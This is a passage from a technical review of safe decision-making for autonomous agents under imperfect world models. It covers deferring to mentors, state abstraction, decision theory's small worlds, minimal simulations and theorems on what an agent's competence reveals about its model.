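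They first prove that if the share of steps at which an agent asks for help goes to zero, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case. For example, suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 each time it is taken. Which one is safe varies freely, so learning the answer for one section doesn't help with the next. Over a million steps, an agent that asks the mentor for the safe action in 1,000 sections must guess in the other 9,000, and takes the risky action about 450,000 times. It has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though the mentor would never be at risk.

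The agent can do much better under two assumptions. The first is that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, which rules out the freely varying sections. The agent follows its learned policy when the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the run gets longer, the share of steps at which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor both go to zero.

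In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor, even though nobody resets it and some of its mistakes would be permanent. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the limits on lost reward and on the number of questions both grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) over *T* steps. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the limit on questions in a million steps is about 32,000 if *n* is 1, 530,000 if *n* is 10, and 930,000 if *n* is 100. The agent starts with no data, so a record of earlier decisions could reduce these numbers considerably.

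The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that recognising unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. In Cao and Bansal's driving test, for example, a filter based on ensemble disagreement did not detect that the car had entered a slippery zone.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose caution depends on its beliefs instead of on a measure of similarity. The agent assigns a probability to every world model in a very large class and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold *β*, such as 95%, and applies maxmin to them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

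They prove that if *β* is high enough, the agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action. For any such event, the class contains a model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before the event cannot distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant until then. As long as the zero-reward model is among those the agent considers, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero.

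Nobody has to tell the agent what the disaster is, but *β* may have to be extremely high. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − *β*)/(*cw*), where *w* is the true model's initial probability and *c* is the ratio between the two models. If *w* is 1 in 1,000 and *c* is 1 in 100, limiting this probability to 1% requires a *β* of 99.99999%. The agent will also be reluctant to do anything new, even if it is harmless. The guarantee also requires the true world to be in the class. The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks it for help less and less often, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. The full calculation cannot be run on a real computer.

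In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a language model to plan for robots that received ambiguous instructions. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, it should ask which one. The language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score. The robot discards those below a threshold, and if more than one remains, it asks a person to choose. The researchers used 400 examples with known answers to set the threshold so that the robot keeps the right step in a chosen share of cases.

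In 50 trials, a robot arm had to sort toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. With a target of 75%, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The guarantee does not depend on how good the language model is, because the planner can make up for a worse model by asking more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the planner still reached the target with a model that was biased towards certain answer letters, but it asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

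The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the 400 examples, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot sees the objects and carries out the steps without error. It is also too weak for serious hazards, because at the study's 99% confidence level, 400 examples cannot guarantee a failure rate below about 1.1%, however often the robot asks for help.

All three approaches rely on the person who takes over. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic when ice blocked the airspeed sensors. Handing over control was reasonable, since the readings no longer made sense. But the pilots did not understand what was happening and stalled the aircraft. It hit the water less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee has a related gap. If every available action would cause the disaster, the agent defers to the mentor,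 and the guarantee holds even though the disaster happens.

### When doing nothing causes the harm

If no one is available to ask, how safe it is for the agent to do nothing depends on what happens when it does nothing. Suppose snow has blocked the shore road and the village is running out of medicine, so that staying put has a payoff of −30. Maxmin then favors crossing with a light load, because the worst payoff for that choice is 4. But if the truck's designers count only the damage it causes by driving, the worst payoff for a light load is −6 and the payoff for staying put is 0. Maxmin then favors staying put, because the model leaves out the people who need the medicine.

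It is not always clear what doing nothing means. For a moving car, it could mean stopping or continuing at the same speed. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had software that delayed hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The cautious response to an uncertain detection was to leave the car's movement unchanged, which made the car more dangerous.

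Stopping can also be safe at the start of a task and dangerous in the middle. The truck can wait on the shore indefinitely, but ice that holds a passing truck may slowly give way under a parked one. A surgical robot can refuse to begin an operation, but if it stops halfway, the patient may bleed to death. An agent that uses stopping as its fallback therefore needs a world model accurate enough to predict what will happen after it stops. It has to make that prediction before each step that could make stopping dangerous, such as driving onto the ice.

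### Possibilities outside every model

The truck's two models differ only in how thick the ice is. But a moving vehicle creates a wave in the water under the ice. At a certain speed, the wave keeps pace with the vehicle and grows, and it can break ice that would easily carry the same load at rest. If neither model includes this wave, the truck may sink even on thick ice.

None of the rules would protect the truck from the wave. Expected utility assigns the wave zero probability, and maxmin and minimax regret use only the two columns in the table. Hansen and Sargent's penalty is infinite for any alternative model that allows an outcome the reference model rules out, so the agent never considers such a model. Info-gap theory allows for any error in the thickness, but no thickness in the truck's model produces a wave. Savage, whose axioms are the standard justification for expected utility,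 meant them only for "small worlds" whose possibilities a person can list.

Designers could add a column called "something else". If they give every action the same payoff there, say −40, the column cannot help the truck choose. It lowers every average but does not change the order of the averages or of the penalised scores, and it adds no regret. Under maxmin, all four actions now tie at −40. The column helps only if some actions do better in it than others, and to fill in those payoffs the designers would have to know something about the danger they have not thought of.

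Cohen and Hutter's agent fills in such a column with the general assumption that unprecedented actions could be disastrous. With this assumption, the truck would tend to avoid driving faster than anyone has before. The assumption works less well when the world changes and a familiar action becomes dangerous. For example, villagers may have crossed the same frozen lake every January for fifty years, but warmer winters can make the ice unsafe.

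A mentor may also know things the agent's models leave out, and a local driver would probably know about the wave. But the truck asks only when a situation looks unfamiliar. If its description of a crossing includes the load and the ice thickness but not the speed, a fast crossing looks the same as the slow ones the driver has already approved.

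## How coarse a model may be

A model that leaves out distinctions, as the truck's model left out speed, is coarse but not necessarily wrong. The prediction that the car will stop from 20 m/s within 45 m is coarse, but it holds for every surface in the Berlin friction measurements. The much more detailed prediction that the car will stop in 25.3 m is wrong for almost all of them.

Every planning agent needs a somewhat coarse model, because each added detail multiplies the number of possible states. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in about a million ways, and forty in about a trillion. Whether the agent is safe depends on which distinctions its model leaves out.

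### Merging similar states

A state abstraction assigns every detailed state to a group called a cell. The agent plans with cells instead of states and follows the same policy everywhere in a cell. It usually models a cell as a weighted average of the rewards and transition probabilities of the states inside.

The strictest rule for merging is bisimulation, which allows two states to share a cell only if every action has the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of leading to each cell. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) describes a task called Upworld, in which an agent earns a reward for reaching the top of a grid ten squares high and four wide. The agent's column doesn't affect how soon it can reach the top, so merging the four squares in each row reduces 40 states to 10 without making the best plan any worse.

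Exact matches are rare in less regular environments, so Abel and colleagues studied four rules that merge states if they are merely similar. Three of the rules use Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the value of taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. For a chosen tolerance ε, two states may share a cell if, for every action, one of these conditions holds:

- The Q-values in the two states differ by at most ε.
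- The expected rewards differ by at most ε, and so do the probabilities of reaching each cell.
- The action's share of the sum of all Q-values differs by at most ε.
- The same share, calculated with e^Q instead of Q, differs by at most ε.

The last two rules can merge a good state with a worse one if the actions compare similarly in both, but the guarantee weakens as the difference between the sums grows.

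Under the first rule, an agent that follows the best plan in the merged model loses at most 2ε/(1 − *γ*)². The proof has three steps, shown here for ε = 0.01, a discount factor *γ* of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Averaging within a cell can shift a Q-value by up to ε, and this can happen again at every later step. With discounting, the shifts add up to at most ε/(1 − *γ*) = 0.2.
2. The merged model may undervalue the best action by 0.2 and overvalue another by 0.2, so the agent may pick an action that is worse by up to 0.4.
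3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, which adds up to at most 0.4/(1 − *γ*) = 8.

The highest possible value is 20, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 0.025. For the other rules, Abel and colleagues prove that merged states still have fairly similar Q-values and then apply the same bound. Under the second rule, the limit on the loss grows with the number of states, and with 100 states it is about 1.5 million times ε.

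They tested the first rule on five small tasks. For each task, they calculated the best policy, merged states with similar Q-values into cells, and measured how well the merged model's best policy performed. The experiments therefore show how much merging is possible, but not how an agent could find the cells without solving the task first. In a taxi task, performance did not drop until ε reached about 0.025, then fell sharply because the cells no longer contained the information needed to deliver the passengers. In an environment with random transitions, performance declined gradually.

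In another task, the agent crossed a minefield, and merging states barely reduced its reward. But an ordinary move earned 0.2 and a move onto a mine earned 0, so the agent usually lost no more than 0.2 by stepping on a mine. The small drop in reward is therefore weak evidence that the agent avoided the mines when it used the merged model.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) derives a tighter bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions. The bound does not depend on the number of states, and it weights each error by how often the agent visits the state, so a large error in a rarely visited state hardly affects it. This suits an agent that maximises average reward, but a serious accident, such as falling down the stairs, can happen in a rarely visited state.

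### Why a constraint needs the worst case

Suppose a robot's model treats two positions on a landing as one. The robot's risk of falling is 0 if it turns around in the middle of the landing and 0.2 if it turns at the top of the stairs. If the model averages these risks with equal weights, it predicts a risk of 0.1 at both positions. If the weights come from recorded data in which 99% of the turns were in the middle, it predicts 0.002 at both.

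That figure is correct as an average over the recorded turns. But if the robot's designers allow a risk of up to 0.01 per turn, a robot using this model could turn at the top of the stairs, where the risk is 20 times the limit. The average may also become wrong once the robot starts planning, for example because the shortest route runs along the edge.

A bound on lost reward does not rule out harm. Like value equivalence, merging states by Q-value ignores any harm that does not affect the robot's reward, such as a scratch on somebody's car, even with a tolerance of zero. Discounting also hides risks that build up slowly over a long plan. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that a merged model with a small error at each step stays close to the truth if later steps are discounted, but can differ from it completely if they are not.

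A sound abstraction avoids the problem by including every outcome that any state in the cell can produce. For the landing, it gives a range of risks from 0 to 0.2, and the robot has to plan for 0.2. In 1997 Thomas Dean and colleagues developed a way to plan with such ranges by calculating a lower and an upper limit on the value of each cell. A plan that meets the safety constraint at the upper limit of risk in every cell also meets it in the detailed model.

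The disadvantage is excess caution, as with other worst-case planning. If the robot has to turn five times on landings like this one, the worst-case chance of a fall under the sound model is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, even if the robot would always turn in the middle. If every cell around its charging station includes a position at the edge of a drop, the robot may have no permitted actions.

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, says a good abstraction should preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning. An agent with a safety constraint needs a fourth property: its model must represent each cell (a group of states treated as one) as at least as dangerous as the most dangerous state in it.

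### Adding detail where false alarms arise

Splitting the landing into two cells would solve the robot's problem, but splitting every cell would bring back the full number of states. Engineers who verify hardware and software add detail only where it helps. In 2000 Edmund Clarke and colleagues described a procedure for this, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Start with a coarse but sound model and search it for a path to a violation.
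2. If there is none, stop. The detailed system is safe, because the coarse model includes everything it can do.
3. If there is one, check whether the detailed system could follow the same path. If it could, the danger is real.
4. If it could not, the path is a false alarm. Split the cell that made it look possible, and search again.

Suppose a detailed map of a 100 m by 100 m warehouse floor records the robot's position to the nearest 10 cm. The map has a million positions, but the search starts with 100 squares of 10 m. One of the squares on the robot's route contains a stairwell, so the robot could fall in the coarse model. The route actually passes 3 m from the stairs, and splitting this one square into 100 squares of 1 m removes the false alarm and leaves 199 squares in total. If another route passes 40 cm from the stairs, splitting one of the smaller squares in the same way may be enough,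 which would bring the total to 298 squares.

The procedure has to start from a sound model, because an averaged model can miss a danger without raising any alarm, and the engineers would then have no reason to add detail. For some systems, the splitting never ends. The procedure also relies on the detailed map, so if that map lacks a stairwell, every coarse version of it does too.

### How much detail the data can support

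An agent that learns its model from data has another reason to merge states, because each cell needs enough observations. Suppose the agent is learning how some quantity varies along a line of length 1, and the quantity changes by at most *L* per unit of length. If the agent divides the line into *k* equal cells, the quantity varies by at most *L*/*k* within each. With *N* observations spread evenly, each cell gets *N*/*k* of them, so random error in its average is about √(*k*/*N*). The total error is roughly

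*L*/*k* + √(*k*/*N*)

More cells reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of cells:

*k* = (2*L*)^(2/3) × *N*^(1/3)

With *L* = 1, this is about 16 cells for a thousand observations and 159 for a million.

| Cells | Error with 1,000 observations | Error with 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.067 |
| 159 | 0.41 | 0.019 |
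| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.033 |

A thousand times as much data therefore justifies only ten times as many cells and reduces the error by a factor of ten. The gain shrinks as the number of state variables grows. With ten variables, by the same calculation, the error falls by a factor of only about 1.8.

The illustration assumes that the quantity changes smoothly, but the risk of a fall changes abruptly at the edge of a stair. It also measures typical error, whereas a safety constraint requires enough observations to rule out rare failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate in a cell is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 observations of that cell without a failure. A million observations are therefore enough for about 330 cells, while a thousand split evenly among 16 cells can only rule out failure rates above about 5%. Merging cells to collect more observations in each does not help much,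 because the result then applies only to the average failure rate across the larger cell.

Published results on learning and planning have the same two terms. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the loss from planning with a learned abstract model is at most

2/(1 − *γ*)² × (approximation error + estimation error)

The approximation error comes from merging different states, and more data does not reduce it. The estimation error falls as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations of the least-observed cell-action pair. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) likewise finds that the guarantee for an agent that observes only cells depends on both errors.

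The bound is useful for comparing abstractions, but it greatly overestimates the actual loss. With *γ* = 0.9, 16 cells and 4 actions, it is uninformative at 95% confidence until each combination of cell and action has about 157,000 observations, or about ten million in total.

In practice nobody knows the approximation error, so Jiang and colleagues propose a test for choosing between a coarse model and a fine one that splits the coarse model's cells. The agent calculates Q-values with the coarse model and updates them once with the data for the fine model. If any value changes by more than twice the fine model's estimation error, the agent adopts the fine model. Otherwise it keeps the coarse one. Jiang and colleagues prove that the test's guarantee matches that of the better model, up to a factor that grows with the horizon.

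Keeping the coarse model by default makes sense for average reward but can be dangerous under a safety constraint. If *γ* is 0.9 and the agent has tried one action in one fine cell only ten times, the threshold is higher than any possible change, so the agent keeps the coarse model however much the other cells differ. The rarely visited cell may be the top of the stairs. It would be safer to keep cells separate until the data show that their risks are similar, and to assume the worst about cells with little data.

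Too much detail can also hurt an agent that has perfect data, if conditions later change. Mustakim and Lehnert tested this with the children's game in which a player searches for an object and hears only "warm" or "cold". Their agent moved on an unlimited grid and chose each action based on its last few moves and the responses to them. They worked out its policy from every history that could arise within a fixed number of steps when it started no more than three steps from the goal. They then tested it from as far as 50 steps away. It made the fewest mistakes when it remembered four steps. With one or two, it could not tell which way to go. With more than four, it often met a history not in its records and had to move at random.

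The agent can at least tell from the failed lookups that its situation is unfamiliar, and it could then stop or ask for help. With a coarser description, it would have matched the new situation to an old one and acted with no sign that anything was different. This helps in a harmless game, where the old answer usually still works, but it could lead the truck to treat a fast crossing as a safe one.

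### Small worlds

People who set out a decision by hand, before there is any data, also have to choose a level of detail. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage called the result a small world. Each of its states stands for many states of the "grand world", which includes everything that could matter. Its outcomes are simplified too. For example, the value of "the robot arrives on time" depends on what happens next. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan one's whole life in the grand world. He also thought that choosing a good small world took judgement and experience, and that nobody could give complete rules for it.

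A finer model can reverse a decision. Suppose a delivery robot can take a lift or a ramp. In its coarse model, the lift works 90% of the time and is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it does not, for an average of 9. The ramp is always worth 8, so the robot takes the lift. A finer model also includes crowding. The lift is crowded a third of the times it works, and is then worth only 4. This lowers its average to 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2, so the robot should take the ramp.

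The coarse description would have led to the right choice if it had valued a working lift at 8, the average over crowded and empty lifts. But the robot's designers would have had to consider crowds to calculate that average. And if the robot were forbidden to enter a crowded lift, no single value for a working lift would be enough.

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce holds that a choice in a small world is rational if the agent has good reason to believe it would make the same choice in the grand world. A decision theory should therefore give an action the same value however finely the agent divides up the states. Richard Jeffrey's theory does this. In Brian Skyrms's formulation, an action's value is an average over the states in any division, weighted by the probability of each state given the action.

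But a value can be the same for every division and still be misleading. Suppose a warehouse floor is wet half the time. A robot that drives slowly skids on 5% of trips over a wet floor and never on a dry one. If it drives fast, it skids on 20% of trips over a wet floor and 1% over a dry one. In the past, the robot drove slowly on 90% of wet floors and 10% of dry ones, so it skidded on 4.5% of its slow trips and only 2.9% of its fast ones. If the robot uses these records to choose a speed before it knows whether the floor is wet, Jeffrey's formula favours driving fast, with or without separate states for wet and dry floors. The formula treats slow driving as evidence that the floor is wet, although driving slowly does not make it wet.

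Causal decision theory uses the same 50% probability of a wet floor whatever the robot does, which gives skid rates of 2.5% for slow driving and 10.5% for fast. In David Lewis's version, this works only if the states are divided finely enough. According to *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory*, Lewis called a division of states "rich" if, within each state, further facts about what causes what would not change the value of an action. Here, wet and dry have to be separate states.

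Joyce objected that people rarely have such a fine division when they make real decisions. Joyce's own version uses how likely each state would be if the agent took the action, which gives the same answer for every division. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) instead proposes to adapt Lewis's theory to small worlds using causal models, which explicitly represent what influences what.

An agent cannot use these repairs to determine whether its small world is good enough. With Joyce's version, the robot can leave wetness out of its states, but it then needs to know that slow driving causes skids 2.5% of the time on an average floor. Its records show 4.5%, and it can correct this figure only by taking wetness into account or running an experiment. Joyce's test has a similar weakness, because an agent that has never thought of the missing factor may have good reason to trust its small world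 and still be wrong.

### The smallest model that gives the same experience

Developers who test AI agents in simulation have to decide how much of the world to include. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) asks how small a simulation can be while no agent, however intelligent, can tell it from the full world. Such a simulation only has to reproduce the agent's interface, which is the probability of every sequence of observations given every sequence of actions.

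In one example, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards but sees only the colour of the top one. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. The deck has 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders. If six cards are red and seven are black, merging all orders that show the same sequence of colours leaves 1,716 states. This merging is a bisimulation, so the robot's experience stays exactly the same.

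Rosas and colleagues describe a model with only about 13² = 169 states, which tracks how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle. These counts are enough only until the robot has gone through the deck once. After that, the colours repeat in the same order, so a model of what the robot can know has to record that order, which takes about 3,400 states.

A model of this kind, whose state contains only what the agent could work out from its own history, is called predictive. Every interface has a unique smallest predictive model, built by merging histories that lead to the same predictions for every possible sequence of future actions. Any agent that predicts perfectly must at least distinguish the histories that lead to different predictions. Engineers can also build the smallest model from parts when one process feeds into another. *From monoliths to modules* (2025)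 proves that combining the smallest predictive models of the two processes gives the smallest predictive model of the whole.

Without the restriction to predictive models, there may be more than one smallest model, and merging states may not produce one. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a lamp whose four colours show whether both buttons work, neither works, only the left works or only the right works. Pressing a button resets the machine at random. An ordinary model needs four states to remember the colour. But each button's chance of working when only the left one works equals its chance when both work, plus its chance when neither works, minus its chance when only the right one works. A model that allows negative probabilities therefore needs only three states. Rosas and colleagues show that allowing negative probabilities always makes it possible to reach the smallest size, but nobody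 can run the resulting model step by step as a simulation or interpret its states.

They require the simulation to match the world exactly, which no learned model will do. Cifuentes examines what happens when the match is only close. Two ordinary models can then behave almost identically even though neither is close to a simplified version of the other. But under mild conditions, a small change in behaviour changes the smallest predictive model only slightly.

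A simulation that reproduces everything an agent can observe may still leave out the harm the agent does. Suppose the robot must never leave the ace of spades on top of the deck. Because the robot sees only colours, the model with 1,716 states contains no aces, and no test in it could reveal a violation. The testers have to add the ace to the outcomes the model must reproduce, which raises the number of states to 12,012, still far below 6.2 billion.

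## What an agent's competence shows about its model

The earlier sections covered how safely an agent can act with a model of a given accuracy. This section covers the reverse question of how accurate an agent's model must be if the agent acts well. Many agents have no separate model that developers could inspect, so it would be useful to be able to infer from an agent's good results that it knows enough about the world to be safe.

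### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. Conant and Ashby measured its success by the entropy of the outcome, which falls as the outcome becomes more predictable.

Conant and Ashby's proof shows less than their title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it only establishes that some optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted this mapping from states to actions as a model, but it can contain no information about the system. For example, a valve that regulates the flow out of a tank is optimal if it is always shut, because the flow is then always zero and its entropy is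 as low as possible. Its mapping gives the same action for every state, so it contains no information about the tank. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a newer version of the theorem, in which an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer does not have to interpret it this way, and a simpler model may describe the regulator better.

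Control theory has a narrower but more informative theorem, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. To cancel a lasting disturbance completely, even if the system differs slightly from its design, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, a cruise control that holds exactly 100 km/h on a steady slope of unknown steepness needs a component that keeps up a constant push after the speed error reaches zero. This component models the steady slope, but the car's model of its brakes may still be useless. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), engineers can also build controllers with such internal models for nonlinear systems, under further conditions.

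### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for agents that can achieve many different goals. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. The agent always observes the state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these next-state probabilities.

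A goal is a sequence of steps that the agent must complete in order. Each step requires one of a set of states or actions to occur now, at the next moment or eventually. The number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ at depth *n* if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible chance.

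Suppose researchers want to find out how likely a robot is to slip when it makes a turn on a certain ramp. They give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then slip on at most *k* of its next ten turns, or press a green button and then slip on more than *k*. The button it presses shows which alternative it is pursuing. If the true probability of a slip is 0.3, the robot should press green when *k* is 2, because the chance of more than two slips is 62%. It should press red when *k* is 3, because the chance of at most three slips is 65%. Since the robot switches to red at three slips in ten, the researchers estimate the probability as 0.3. They can do this without looking inside the robot or waiting for it to finish its turns.

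A robot with a low failure rate can switch at the wrong *k* only if the two alternatives are about equally likely, which limits the error. Each turn adds two steps to the goal, so *N* turns give a depth of 2*N* + 1. For agents that do not choose at random, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate of a true probability *P* satisfies

error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The bound shrinks as the goals get deeper, just as longer plans require a better model. So even a poor agent must have an accurate model if it maintains its success rate on very deep goals. Raising δ from 0.04 to 0.9 roughly triples the bound, but making the goals about ten times as deep brings it back down.

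By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no such model. Suppose a robot has to open a door with its next action, and one button is more likely to work than another. The robot only needs to know which button is better to choose perfectly, whether the probabilities are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer a limit on any probability from such an agent's choices. An agent that always takes the safest next step may therefore not know whether that step is safe enough.

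The researchers tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned models from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and used them to plan. The researchers then tried to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average error fell roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at 4%. With 10,000 steps of experience, the error was 0.066 for goals of depth 10 and 0.031 for depth 200, and deeper goals did not reduce it further. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models, because 10,000 steps give about 100 observations of each action in each state, and an estimate from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03 if the true probability is 0.2.

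Every agent in the experiment failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but the method still worked. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance. However, the experimenters had built a model into every agent, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices but does not test whether agents built without a model develop one.

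### Rare disasters

The bound limits the absolute error, and an absolute error can be tiny but still much larger than the probability of a rare event. With *n* = 50 and δ = 0.04, the limits are:

| True probability | Largest error | Error relative to the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.6 times |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.1 times |
| 0.001 | 0.0065 | 6.5 times |

If a disaster has a probability of 1 in 100, an estimate of zero is within the error limit. Reducing that limit to half the true probability would require goals with a depth of about 830, or about 8.3 million if the disaster's probability were 1 in a million.

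The method also rounds small probabilities down to zero. A goal of depth 49 allows 24 turns on the ramp. If the robot slips on 1% of turns, it has a 79% chance of never slipping, so it should choose "no slips" over "at least one". It should make the same choice, and give the same answers to the other questions, if slipping is impossible or if the risk is as high as 2.8%. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not have to learn low-probability transitions.

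Other goals would reveal more about the robot's model. Suppose the robot can succeed either by slipping on its next turn or by slipping exactly twice in 24 turns. The second is more likely if the risk per turn is 1%, and the first if it is 0.1%. A robot that chose correctly in both cases would have to tell these risks apart. But developers rarely test how well a robot can cause accidents.

Ordinary goals demand much less knowledge of accidents. A robot can fall down the stairs repeatedly and still achieve the goal "eventually reach the charging station". The theorem's goals also don't include a condition that must hold throughout, which is the usual form of a safety constraint. The theorem assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible disasters.

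### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. Suppose an agent's chance of achieving some goal is 95% of the best possible. If it must achieve that goal 14 times in a row, its chance falls to 49% of the best possible, and enough repetitions will take it below any minimum set for competence. They therefore propose to certify one transition at a time, such as slipping on a particular ramp, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition.

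They ask the agent to choose between exactly *r* slips in *N* turns and exactly *r* + 1. A perfect agent switches to the smaller number when (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1) exceeds the true probability, so the questions divide the range from 0 to 1 into *N* + 1 equal parts. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(*N* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ)

With *N* = 50 and δ = 0.04, this bound is 0.022 for *P* = 0.5 and 0.011 for *P* = 0.01. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.10 and 0.021, which are much higher. The theorem is stated with *N* as the depth of the goal, but in the proof *N* is the number of turns, and 50 turns make a goal of depth 101. The table compares the bounds at equal depth.

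| Goal depth | True probability | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 51 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

The new bound is about three times as tight for common events but hardly tighter for rare ones. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100, the error can exceed the probability even at a depth of 101.

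The certification algorithm takes a transition's true probability as an input, computes which probabilities are consistent with the agent's choices, and certifies the transition if the true one is among them. Lu and colleagues say that testers can get the true probability from a simulator, recorded data or targeted measurements. Such an audit can therefore show whether an agent's choices agree with what the testers already know, but it cannot reveal risks they have not measured.

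The algorithm can also certify an agent that is badly wrong about a rare event. Suppose the robot acts on a model that puts the risk of slipping at one in a million, while the true risk is 1 in 100. With 50 turns and δ = 0.04, the robot always chooses the smaller number of slips, and the algorithm places the probability between 0 and 0.0204. The true value is in this range, so the transition passes. The algorithm's estimate of 0.0098 is almost exactly right, although the robot's own figure is 10,000 times too low. The algorithm returns this estimate, which is close to the middle of its lowest range, for any sufficiently rare event.

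Lu and colleagues tested only transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Certified transitions had much smaller errors than the rest, which is unsurprising, since the algorithm had compared the agent's choices with the true values. With δ = 0.01, the share of transitions certified fell from 26% at *N* = 25 to 3.2% at *N* = 400. A maze experiment gives better evidence that the certificates are useful. The agent fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route when the researchers put them at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

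Lu and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone cannot establish whether an agent's model is correct, because a policy that fails in the real world may be a good one in some other world. The car that braked too late on the wet road, for example, would have stopped in time if its braking figure had been right. An observer could infer that figure from how the car braked, but would need to know how the wet road affects braking to tell that the figure was wrong. Richens and colleagues make the related point that their questions recover an agent's model if one assumes that the agent acts well according to that model, rather than in reality.

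### Adapting to a changed world

An agent that must cope with changes in its environment also needs to model what causes what. Suppose a car's software has learned that roads are usually wet when the windscreen wipers are on. This rule fails when a mechanic turns on the wipers on a dry day. To respond correctly when told about this change, the software has to represent that rain causes both the wet road and the use of the wipers, and that wipers do not make roads wet.

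Richens and Everitt prove that this holds in general for an agent that makes a single decision which does not affect the environment. Researchers tell the agent how they have changed the environment, and its loss is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible one. If the loss stays small for a sufficiently large set of changes, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model, which specifies what influences what and how strongly. For small losses, the model's error is proportional to the loss. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can adapt with a small loss.

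The proof relies on finding the point at which a change alters the best decision. Suppose braking late is worth 1 on a dry road and −3 on a wet one, while braking early is always worth 0. The car should brake late as long as the chance of a wet road is below 25%. Suppose researchers then tell the car that a sprinkler will wet the road with probability *q*, and raise *q* until the car switches to early braking. If it switches at *q* = 1/6, the chance of a wet road without the sprinkler must be 10%, since 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.1 = 0.25.

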